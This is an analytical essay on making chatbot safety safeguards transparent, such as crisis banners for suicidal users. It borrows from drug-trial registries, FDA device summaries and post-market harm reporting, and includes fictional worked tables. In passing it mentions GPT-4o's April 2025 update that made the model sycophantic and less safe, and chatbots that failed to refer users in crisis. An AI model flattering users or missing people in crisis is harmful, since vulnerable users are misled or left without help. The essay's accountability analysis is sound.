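The number of cases matters as much as the pass mark. If the banner's true sensitivity is 93%, it should fail a test with a 95% pass mark. But it would have about a 46% chance of passing by luck if the test used 40 suicidal conversations, and about a 7% chance if it used 400. A company that wanted an easy pass could therefore choose a small test, though readers could see the test's size in the registry entry.

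Companies could also set themselves a low pass mark. A mark of 60% would be legal under a pure disclosure rule, but the company would have to defend in public why it accepts missing two in five suicidal users. A company that failed its test would have to publish the failure. This would not automatically block the release, but launching the product without fixing the banner would be awkward.

The one-year deadline for drug trials would be too late here, because the company might have replaced the tested version several times by then. The company should publish results when people start using the product, or within a month of the test if there's no release. The one-month deadline covers safeguards that the company tests and then abandons. The study of approved drugs left out the equivalent cases, which are drugs that were tested but never approved.

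### Practising in private

Under this scheme, a company could easily run a chatbot test on its own servers 20 times, then register the twenty-first run and report an excellent result. Drug registries mostly avoid this weakness because a company can't secretly run a large drug trial before registering it, since hundreds of patients and doctors would know.

A company that rehearses until its banner catches nearly everyone has done what the regulator wanted. But if it rehearses on the same conversations that it will use in the registered test, it may fix only those cases, so the test needs conversations that the company hasn't seen. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies hold secret test sets under controlled access, along with public registration of the kinds of harm, the sampling plan and the decision criteria. An outside body could draw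 fresh cases from such a set after the company had filed its entry.

A counselling charity could hardly pay for that alone. If a company uses its own cases, it should say so in the entry, and readers should trust the result less.

### Leaked questions, delays and constant updates

A public entry only has to describe the test cases, so it would not leak the questions into models' training data, as companies may fear. The company can deposit the conversations themselves with the registry under seal, or publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. An auditor who later receives the file can then check that it is the original. ClinicalTrials.gov already keeps some entries private for a time. If a trial concerns a device that the FDA has not yet authorised, the site normally withholds the entry until the FDA authorises the device.

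Test questions become less useful over time even when they stay secret, because the company learns from its failures. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for generating personalised content, shows how to deal with this on a small scale. The researchers fixed their test cases, scoring rules and stopping point in advance, limited how many times they could change the system, and recorded every failed attempt. If they tuned the system on cases whose results they had already seen, they could not present those cases again as independent evidence. A chatbot registry could adopt that last rule almost unchanged.

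The objection about speed has some merit. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for compulsory registration of AI research, acknowledges that researchers who register their plans report more stress and longer projects, although those researchers recommend the practice overall. But a company must decide most of the fields in the table before it can run the test anyway, and writing them down might take an hour. OpenAI's own researchers managed to fix their main predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real failure rates.

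A company can release an urgent repair before registering a test of it, but it still has to register the test before running it. If a company discovers on a Friday that its chatbot is giving children instructions for self-harm, it should release the fix at once and register the test the following week.

Constant updates are a harder problem, because a company that changes its product every few days can't write a new entry each time. It could file a standing entry, which describes a test once and commits the company to running it on a schedule, such as monthly and with every new model. Each run would add a dated line with the version and the result. Without a schedule, the company could rerun the test until it passed. If it ran the useless instruction from the earlier example through a fresh test every month, it could expect a pass by chance about once every 20 months, and anyone reading the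 standing entry would see the failures before and after it.

A standing entry would also let outsiders notice when a safeguard gets worse, which is difficult with system cards because companies drop old tests from them. It would not reveal a failure that the company didn't test for, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, but outsiders could see from the list of entries that the test was missing.

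## Summarising how well the safeguards work: the device summary

A registry could give a hospital dozens of dated results for one chatbot, but the hospital would still need a single document summarising the evidence for the version on sale. Medical devices have such a document, although the law requires far more in some summaries than in others.

### What the summaries must contain

In the United States, the maker of a high-risk device, such as an implanted defibrillator, needs premarket approval (PMA). To get it, the maker must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The eCFR's *Procedures for review of a PMA* requires the FDA to then publish a detailed summary of the evidence behind its decision, including any harmful effects. The maker may send a draft, but the summary is the FDA's own document, and its reviewers must rearrange any draft to fit the agency's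 template.

FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED) Template* has 17 headings. Reviewers state who should use the device, who never should, what the alternatives are, and whether the maker has withdrawn the device from sale in any country for safety reasons. They list each laboratory test with the result needed to pass. For the main clinical study, they describe the design, how many enrolled patients remained at the end, the patients' characteristics, and both the good and bad results. They also report how many of the investigators worked for the manufacturer.

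The template is especially good at revealing missing evidence. If nobody analysed the results by age or sex, for example, reviewers must say so. A company writing a system card can leave the subject out, and readers may not notice.

Very few AI devices get a summary like this. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Only three had gone through premarket approval. Another 668 had used the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same purpose and that any differences in technology don't make it less safe or effective. The other 20 had used De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

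The manufacturer writes the 510(k) summary. eCFR's *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* requires the summary to identify the older device, describe the new one and its intended use, and compare their technology. If the FDA's decision also relied on tests, the manufacturer must add "a brief discussion" of them. For clinical tests, the discussion should describe, "where applicable", the people tested and the data on safety or effectiveness. The rule doesn't mention sample size, sensitivity or false alarms.

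The FDA's 2014 guidance on this route covers devices of all kinds. In it, the agency says it intends to check the summaries for accuracy and completeness. It encourages manufacturers to write a summary, but allows them to file a short statement instead, promising to supply the information to people who ask for it. According to the guidance, the agency's main device office requested clinical data for fewer than 10% of submissions, so for many devices there may have been little clinical evidence to summarise.

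Lin and colleagues warn that small risks can accumulate when each device is compared with a predecessor that reached the market in the same way. System cards have a similar weakness when they report only whether a new model did better or worse than the last one. Suppose a deployer treats a new version as equivalent if its crisis banner's sensitivity, the share of suicidal users it catches, is at most one percentage point lower than the previous version's. After ten new versions, sensitivity could fall from 95% to 85% even though every version passed. A safeguard summary should therefore report the actual rate as well as the comparison.

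The European Union's counterpart is the summary of safety and clinical performance, which manufacturers must write for implants and devices in the highest risk class. It covers the device's purpose, the patients it suits, the alternatives, the clinical evidence, the remaining risks and the training that users need. The manufacturer must write it so that the intended users and, where relevant, patients can understand it. This is a better rule about readers than either American summary has. A notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, validates the text.

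Most medical software doesn't need a device summary, because it usually falls into a lower risk class (IIa), according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The European Commission wants to narrow the requirement further, to devices whose technical documents a notified body must assess, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). Under the same proposal, notified bodies would no longer validate the summaries separately, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*.

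### What the audits found

The largest audit to produce an overall score covered the American summaries of 1,012 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2024. Researchers checked each summary for 17 kinds of information about how the manufacturer built and tested the model. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. After the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published voluntary principles for good machine learning practice in 2021, the average score rose by 0.88 points.

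Lin and colleagues found similar gaps. Of the summaries for the 691 devices they studied, 46.7% did not give a study design, 53.3% did not give a sample size and 71.8% did not report the results of a safety assessment. Only 4.5% described the demographics of the people in the study, and 24.0% gave the device's sensitivity.

Some of the summaries that did count as reporting a safety assessment revealed very little. Lin and colleagues reproduce a passage about Hepatic VCAR, GE's software for liver scans. The passage lists risk analysis, design reviews, performance testing and safety testing, but gives no results for any of them.

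The share of summaries that included an assessment of demographic bias rose from 2.5% for devices authorised before 2021 to 19.3% for those authorised from 2021 onwards, but the share that gave results of a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI and found a similar shift. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5%, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%.

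Bias in AI drew a lot of attention in those years, so manufacturers may have written more about it and less about other things. Changes in the mix of devices could also explain part of the shift. But a company can leave safety results out of a summary only if the form allows it.

Salih and colleagues' headline result is that 24.7% of 519 summaries had no evidence on any of the six principles. That figure makes manufacturers look better than they should, because the researchers started with 1,105 summaries and excluded 586 in which they found no relevant evidence. With those included, 714 of the 1,105, or about 65%, had none.

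Europe does not seem to do better. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored 14 medical AI products on the information available about them, and the scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. The public could find out the inputs and outputs of all 14 products, but the source of the training data for only five.

The American audits agree with one another, but they aren't independent confirmations because they covered many of the same devices. Comparing the routes to market gives better evidence that the form itself matters. In Lin and colleagues' data, the results of a safety assessment were missing for 72.8% of the 510(k) devices, nine of the 20 De Novo devices and one of the three with premarket approval. The last two groups are tiny, and the FDA demands more evidence for such devices anyway, so the templates can't explain the whole difference. Still, the fixed form at ClinicalTrials.gov seems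 to have had a similar effect on the reporting of serious harms.

Companies can comply with a duty to publish a summary while publishing almost nothing, so drafters have to specify in the law which facts the summary must include.

### Evidence that the public can't see

A device may have been tested even if its summary is nearly empty. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, point out that what manufacturers submit, what FDA staff review and what the public sees are not the same. A preprint, *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, argues that critics sometimes infer weak testing from what may only be weak disclosure. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who found few registered trials of AI devices, accept that they may have missed companies' unpublished studies.

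One audit allows a rough test of this explanation. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public records of 903 devices. The records reported a clinical study for 505 of them. For 218, or 24%, the manufacturer stated that there had been no study, and for the other 180 the records didn't say.

Undisclosed clinical studies can't explain the 218, because in those cases the evidence doesn't exist. But 259 of the 505 records that mentioned a study did not give its design. The FDA's reviewers would normally have known the design, so that information is probably in the agency's files.

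A hospital has to choose without knowing which is the case, and Windecker and colleagues' figures on recalls suggest that it should be wary when a record doesn't say whether a device was studied. By August 2024, 2.6% of the devices with a reported study had been recalled, compared with 7.8% of those with none and 7.2% of those whose records didn't say. A buyer who took silence to mean that there was no study would have judged the risk of a recall about right. But hardware could account for much of the difference, because recalls affected 12% of the devices that included hardware and only 2% of those that were purely software, and a clinical study wouldn't have prevented a hardware fault such as a cracked handle.

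The makers of general chatbots can't offer the same defence. No regulator normally reviews a chatbot's crisis banner before release, so if the deployer doesn't publish the size of its test, nobody outside the company may have seen it. The FDA is still working out what it would ask for. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper seeking advice on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots (FDA, 2026). MedTech Dive reported that the agency also plans to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices. That draft suggests putting a model card in the public summary, which is a good idea, but manufacturers don't have to follow guidance.

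### Choosing the fields

CHART, a 2025 checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice, already contains some of the fields a safeguard summary needs. CHART asks researchers to identify the exact model and version, report their prompts and the dates they used them, explain how they judged the answers, and justify the number of cases. A deployer could report all of these too. But CHART lets researchers choose their own performance measures, and a company with that freedom would tend to choose flattering ones.

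Lui and Wang propose measures that would be harder to present in a flattering way. For each relevant group of patients, a manufacturer would publish the error rates, their uncertainty, the passing threshold and what the errors mean for patients. It would also describe the people and settings that nobody had tested. These are suggestions for further research, and nobody has tried them on readers. Lui and Wang also suspect that dense technical summaries look complete but are hard to challenge, which is a reason to keep the form to one page.

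The central numbers come from sorting every test conversation into one of four groups. If the user is in crisis, the banner either catches the case or misses it. If the conversation is harmless, the banner either raises a false alarm or correctly stays away. Then:

- Sensitivity = caught ÷ (caught + missed)
- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly left alone)
- Share of alarms that are correct = caught ÷ (caught + false alarms)

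Each rate also needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which cases the test included. If a company repeated its test many times with fresh cases and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. For a rate p measured on n cases, the usual approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A banner that appears for 360 of 400 suicidal users has a sensitivity of 90%, with an interval from about 87% to 93%.

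The interval accounts only for chance variation. If clinicians wrote 400 unusually clear cries for help, the banner's sensitivity with real users could be far below 87%, and no calculation from those cases would reveal it. The summary therefore has to state where the cases came from.

### From rates to people

Rates are hard to picture, so the summary should also turn them into numbers of people. In an invented example, a health chatbot has 10 million conversations a year, and the user is in a suicidal crisis in 0.15% of them, or 15,000. That share is at least plausible, because OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, though a share of users isn't the same as a share of conversations. In the example, the banner has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

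| | User in crisis | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner appears | 13,500 | 99,850 | 113,350 |
| No banner | 1,500 | 9,885,150 | 9,886,650 |
| Total | 15,000 | 9,985,000 | 10,000,000 |

The banner misses 1,500 people in crisis. It also appears in 99,850 harmless conversations, so only 13,500 of its 113,350 appearances, or about 12%, are correct. Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly all conversations are harmless.

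Whether 12% is acceptable depends on what the safeguard does. An unnecessary hotline number takes up a second or two of the user's time. If the system called the police at every alarm, it would send officers to nearly 100,000 people who were in no danger. If staff spent five minutes reviewing each alarm, they would need about 9,400 hours a year, or roughly five people working full time. Deployers should therefore state in the summary what happens after an alarm.

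The example also shows why a rule shouldn't accept overall accuracy, the share of all conversations that the safeguard handles correctly. This banner's accuracy is 99.0%. A banner that never appeared would miss every crisis, yet its accuracy would be 99.85% because it would handle every harmless conversation correctly.

Suppose that sensitivity falls to 70% in long conversations. If all 15,000 crises arose in long conversations, the banner would miss 4,500 people instead of 1,500. If a third of them did, it would miss 1,000 people in short conversations and 1,500 in long ones, or 2,500 in total. A company that tested only short conversations could report 90% sensitivity in good faith and still underestimate the number of people missed by 1,000 a year.

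A deployer can't easily find these missed cases by reading its logs. In the first version of the example, about one in 6,600 of the conversations without a banner involves a crisis, so a random sample of 1,000 would have an 86% chance of containing none. Reading more of the conversations that the filter scored just below its threshold would be quicker, provided the deployer then corrected for the sample not being random. But this would not catch crises that the filter scored very low because of something like a normal lab result. To find those, the deployer would need to write test cases.

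### When a test finds no failures

The approximation for the confidence interval does not work when a safeguard passes every test, which is the result companies would most like to publish. With no failures in 300 tests, for example, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the company had proved that the safeguard never fails.

A better approach is to ask how high the safeguard's true failure rate could be if it passed every test. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300 tests. A perfect score is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a failure rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, the safeguard would miss up to 150 of 15,000 people in crisis.

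After n tests without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. To bring that upper limit down to one in 1,000, a company would need around 3,000 such tests. That is a lot of work for human testers but fairly easy with simulated users. The cases need to differ, because we would learn very little about other conversations from running one conversation 3,000 times with slightly different wording.

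The form should therefore print "0 failures in 300 tests; the true rate could be as high as 1%" and never just "100%".

### A completed summary

The summary below describes a crisis banner like the one in the registry example, after a larger test. The company and all its results are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Health chatbot 4.3, tested June 2 with its instructions, filters and memory switched on |
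| Safeguard | A banner linking to a crisis line. Staff do not review the alarms |
| Intended users | Adults writing in English |
| Not tested | Users under 18, other languages, voice conversations |
| Cases | 800 conversations with a suicidal user and 10,000 harmless ones. Clinicians wrote the first group; the second is a random sample of real conversations that two clinicians judged harmless |
| Sensitivity, up to 20 messages | 360 of 400, or 90% (95% confidence interval 87% to 93%) |
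| Sensitivity, over 100 messages | 280 of 400, or 70% (65% to 74%) |
| False alarm rate | 100 of 10,000, or 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%) |
| Expected each year | In 10 million conversations: 15,000 crises, 2,500 of them missed, and about 100,000 false alarms. Assumes that a third of crises arise in long conversations |
| Quality of the answers | In the 800 crisis cases, the chatbot's own words gave useful help in 600, turned the user away in 120 and put the user at risk in 80 |
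| Known failure | In short conversations, the banner appeared for 195 of 200 suicidal users without lab results but only 165 of 200 who mentioned normal ones |
| Pass mark, registered in advance | Sensitivity of at least 95% at both lengths: failed. False alarm rate of at most 2%: passed |
| Previous version, same cases | Sensitivity of 84% in short conversations and 61% in long ones |
| Reason for release | Version 4.3 misses fewer people than 4.2. A repair for long conversations is due in August |
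| Who did the work | Company staff ran the test and wrote this summary. No outside body has checked it |
| Line shown to users | "In our tests, this chatbot failed to show a crisis line to 3 in 10 suicidal people in long conversations. If you are thinking about suicide, call or text 988 now." |

A hospital could learn things from this page that a single score wouldn't show. It should test the product before using it on a ward for teenagers. If its patients often paste in lab results, the headline figure of 90% is too high for them, because the banner caught only 82.5% of such cases even in short conversations. The hospital might also decide to end each conversation after 20 messages, which the company's figures would support.

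The entry on expected numbers is the weakest because it depends on estimates of how common crises are and how many of them arise in long conversations. If crises were twice as common as the company thinks, it would miss 5,000 people a year instead of 2,500. The company should publish both estimates, as it does here, so that a buyer with better information about its own patients can recalculate the figure.

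The same form would work for other safeguards with small changes. For referrals to urgent medical care, the cases would be emergencies and minor complaints, and the deployer would report how many emergencies the chatbot failed to refer. The deployer of a debt-advice chatbot could report how many users facing eviction were not referred to a lawyer. Each safeguard needs its own page, because averaging the results for a good crisis banner and a poor check on drug interactions would misrepresent both.

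A small charity would struggle to collect 800 crisis cases, even if its own banner were the only safeguard it had to test. If the banner caught 36 of 40 suicidal cases, its sensitivity would be 90%, the same as in the company's example above, but the confidence interval would run from about 77% to 96%. Publishing even that wide range would give users much more information than most chatbot users can find today.

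## Reporting harm and changes after release

A safeguard summary describes how one version of a chatbot performed in tests. The public then starts using the chatbot, and the company soon changes it.

Even well-designed tests will miss some rare failures. Suppose a health chatbot gives potentially fatal advice in one conversation in 100,000. A company that tests it on 10,000 realistic conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing that advice. If the chatbot then has 10 million conversations a year, it will give potentially fatal advice about 100 times a year.

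Drug trials miss rare side effects for the same reason. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020 through a faster route, which accepts indirect signs of benefit such as shrinking tumours. By April 2025 the agency had taken safety action on 36 of them, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Most of the 36 got new warnings on their labels. Six drugs got a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

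Those drugs reached patients on unusually thin evidence, so their record may be worse than average, but other drugs also turn out to have safety problems after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites research in which about a third of new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. It also cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years. Only half of the new boxed warnings in that older study came within seven years of the drug's introduction. Few chatbot versions last two years, so a regulator that waited as long for evidence would mostly learn about products that are no longer available.

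A chatbot's safeguards can also get worse when the company means to improve them. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, the settings, instructions and filters that it applies to accounts it believes belong to teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, compares tests run just before the launch and again afterward, with the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. Some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, but others got worse. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. OpenAI may have changed other things in the same weeks, so the new mode did not necessarily cause every decline, but a parent would want to know about the declines whatever the cause.

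### How medicine collects reports of harm

American drug companies must tell the FDA about a serious side effect that isn't on the label within 15 days of learning of it. Device makers normally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one. Hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused. Doctors and patients can report problems but usually don't have to. The FDA has long kept the drug reports in a database called FAERS and the device reports in another called MAUDE, and the public can search both.

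These databases are useful for noticing unusual patterns, such as several cases of a rare liver failure among people taking the same new drug. They are poor at measuring how common a harm is, because they don't record how many people used the product without trouble. If 200 of the ten million people taking one drug report harm, and 50 of the one million taking another do, the second drug has 2.5 times as many reports per user, even though the first has four times as many reports in total.

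Even the rate per user depends on whether people report harm. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% of drug side effects went unreported. News coverage can also cause a sudden rise in reports about a drug that has not become more dangerous.

A report also doesn't establish the cause. Reports of this kind led to the suicide warnings on varenicline, a stop-smoking drug, but a later trial did not support those warnings. Following a known group of patients supplies the missing total of people who took the drug, but it doesn't establish the cause either. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* includes a study in which 40% of patients had an adverse event and 30% had one that might have been due to the drug. The study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many of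 them would have become ill without the drug.

The FDA can require a company to run a further study after approval, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes. A chatbot regulator would need a similar power to find out whether suspected harms are real.

Early collections of chatbot reports already have the same weaknesses. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports, 95 from users and 90 from other people. Delusions featured in 102 of them, but this doesn't tell us how common delusions are among chatbot users. The two groups also reported problems at different rates. Loss of insight, meaning the person could no longer recognise their beliefs as mistaken, appeared in 60% of the second-hand reports but only 22% of the first-hand ones. Compulsive use appeared in 4% of the second-hand reports and 21% of the first-hand ones.

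Someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to report it, and his sister may not know that he talks to the chatbot until four every morning. A reporting form for chatbots should be open to relatives and friends, and should record who filled it in.

Counting harm from public lists of AI incidents is even harder. One entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Companion Chatbots Expose Australian Children to Harmful Content* (2026), covers four companion products and an unknown number of children. The entry is based on a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which questioned the four companies and published a summary of their answers. The report found that most of the products failed to refer users to support when they talked about suicide or self-harm. A regulator can compare companies better by asking them all the same questions than by waiting for users to complain.

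### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The best-known figures on how often chatbot users are in trouble come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October.

| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
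| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The three groups overlap, so we can't add them. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem and looked for matches in real use. It explains that a system sensitive enough to find rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. But it doesn't publish how often its system makes either kind of mistake, or whether it corrected the estimates for them. The correction is simple:

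Estimated true number = number flagged × share of flags that are correct ÷ sensitivity

Suppose the 0.15% has not been corrected for detection errors. If half of the flags were correct and the system caught 90% of real cases, the true share would be about 0.08%. If 90% of the flags were correct but the system caught only half of real cases, the true share would be 0.27%, more than three times as high. OpenAI said the figures were initial and might change materially, but readers need these two rates to judge by how much.

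Definitions can matter even more. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied two definitions to the same 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% involved real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90% touched on mental health at all.

McBain and colleagues also published the error rates of their AI classifier, which caught 87% of relevant conversations and was right in 67% of the cases it flagged. It wrongly flagged 5% of irrelevant conversations. False positives at that rate could alone produce a figure close to the higher estimate of 4.90%, so that estimate is much less certain than its confidence interval of 4.84% to 4.95% implies. Readers can see this only because the researchers disclosed the error rates.

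OpenAI's post omits how often ChatGPT failed the people it had identified, which is what a parent or regulator would most want to know. The company estimated that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, its update cut answers that fell short of its standards by 65%, but it didn't give the rate before or after. It also didn't break the figures down by age or country. Even a published failure rate would depend on who graded the answers, since the clinicians who graded ChatGPT's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

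Later publications haven't filled these gaps. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long, difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but doesn't update the 0.15% figure. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier that triggers a crisis banner on claude.ai, but doesn't give the number of times the banner appears or the classifier's error rates.

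In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. Teenagers used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). This average reveals little about the heaviest users, who may be most at risk.

OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. The company offered this as a sign that the reminders work, but many conversations would have ended in those five minutes anyway. To find out how many, OpenAI would need a comparison group that saw no reminder.

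### What a deployer could report

A quarterly report could be short. This one is for the fictional health chatbot whose crisis banner failed its test in long conversations.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 2.5 million, July to September |
| Detected crises | The banner appeared in 28,000 conversations. Staff read a random 1,000 of them and judged that 110 involved a real crisis, which implies about 3,100 in total |
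| Confirmed failures | 61 crises without a banner: 3 in a random sample of 10,000 conversations without one, 40 from complaints, 18 from a targeted search |
| Complaints | 310 about safety, 290 of them answered, in a median of 4 days |
| Time to repair | Median of 9 days from confirming a fault to fixing it. Slowest, 41 days. Two faults still open |

The three failures in the random sample are the most informative because they can be used to estimate the total. They imply that the banner missed about 750 people over the quarter, although with so few cases the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 150 to 2,200. The 58 failures from complaints and searches can't be used this way, but they are more likely to show what went wrong.

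Deployers should make it easy to complain, and they should accept complaints from people other than the user. Anthropic has procedures for safety concerns reported by users or third parties, so counting these reports should not be much extra work.

Disclosing how long safeguards take to become active would also settle some arguments. The Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's account, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The institute answered that it had left some accounts linked for long enough. If OpenAI had published the usual delay, the testers could have waited, and parents would have known that alerts might not work for the first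 few hours.

In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, the institute had already listed among the unknowns how long an alert takes to reach a parent and how often the system fails to send one. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature alerts an adult whom the user has chosen. Trained staff review every notification, and OpenAI tries to finish the review within an hour. A deployer that sets such a goal should publish how often it meets that target. There is some reason to doubt that reviewers keep up, since Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team overwhelmed by disturbing messages.

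### Companies that look harder find more

Suppose two companies each run a chatbot that fails 1,000 people in a quarter. One company reads few conversations and confirms 50 failures, while the other searches carefully and confirms 500. If a newspaper compared the two reports, the careful company would look ten times worse, and its managers might well decide to search less next time.

The cancer drugs may be an example of this. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies had to examine safety, 12 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring may help find harm. But the FDA may have asked for safety analyses of the drugs it was already worried about, and 13 drugs are too few to tell whether monitoring made the difference.

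The simplest remedy is for deployers to publish their detection method and its error rates next to every count, along with the number of conversations that human reviewers read. They also have to choose the right error rates. In a 2025 study of 4.5 million conversations, Anthropic disclosed that it refined its method until human and AI labels agreed more than 80% of the time. Publishing the figure was good practice, but overall agreement has the same weakness as overall accuracy, since a classifier that never detected a crisis would still agree with human reviewers nearly all the time.

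A regulator could also have every deployer check a random sample of the same size, using the same definitions, and compare companies only on the results. Failures that a company found by searching would still be reported but wouldn't affect its ranking. The definitions could follow McBain and colleagues, who recommend separate figures for crises, for requests for help with a clinical problem, and for broader emotional conversations. The regulator should penalize companies for hiding a serious failure or leaving it unrepaired, but not for finding one.

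### Which changes need a new test

A deployer can't repeat every test after every minor change, but it should retest a safeguard when it changes the model, the standing instructions, the filters, the memory or the age check, or when it opens the product to a new group or language. It should also retest after a sudden rise in complaints or confirmed failures, even if it believes it has changed nothing, because the developer may have changed the model.

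Switching between models from the same family counts as a change too. Anthropic had several Claude models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, including some that older versions had handled badly. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 73% for Sonnet 4.5. A company that moved its counselling app from Opus to Sonnet to save money might reduce the app's safety more than it expected.

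Deployers should change the warning to users when a new result falls outside the confidence interval of the old one. If the published sensitivity is 90%, with an interval from 87% to 93%, and the new result is 84%, they should change the warning that day. When a danger to life is confirmed, they should change it at once, without waiting to measure how common the danger is.

Deployers should also publish a dated entry for every change on the list above, so that researchers can match it to a rise or fall in reported harm. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let the evaluation group METR compare how people used Anthropic's coding tool before and after a model release. It would be valuable to compare crisis conversations in the same way.

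### Hazard numbers and changes approved in advance

In software security, each publicly known vulnerability gets a number, called a CVE, so that everyone who uses the software can check whether their version has the fault. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), who work for the software company Red Hat, propose doing the same for AI, with identifiers called AI Safety Hazard (ASH) numbers. Their system card would include a log of known hazards, the safeguard against each one, and a dated history of fixes.

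Their worked example is an imaginary health chatbot. The company learns from user reports that the chatbot can give dangerous medical advice when people frame questions around celebrity wellness trends. Its safety team labels the fault ASH-2025-0142. Engineers make a filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions and instruct the chatbot to defer to a doctor when wellness trends come up. The company then publishes a new version of the card, listing the hazard, the fix and the date.

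This would be especially helpful to deployers that rent a model. If 50 companies build on the same one, a single number for each fault lets them all ask whether it affects their products and whether the developer has fixed it. The card is also meant to be readable by software, so a hospital could automatically block an update with an unrepaired hazard.

But the imaginary entry omits how many users got the bad advice, how long the repair took and any test result showing that the repair worked. It also links to an incident report that only company staff can open. In an earlier entry, the company states that it adjusted the model to make it faster and that this affected no safety components. Readers should want a test result for that claim too, because GPT-4o's April 2025 update unintentionally made the model less safe.

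Sidhpurwala and colleagues prefer a central body to assign the numbers, but they would let each company number its own hazards until such a body exists. They admit this could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion. A company that names its own hazards can also choose a bland description, or classify an embarrassing failure as a variant of an old one. A regulator that already ran a registry of safety tests could assign the numbers fairly cheaply.

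A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA authorise frequent changes to a device in advance. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Any other significant change needs the usual review. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

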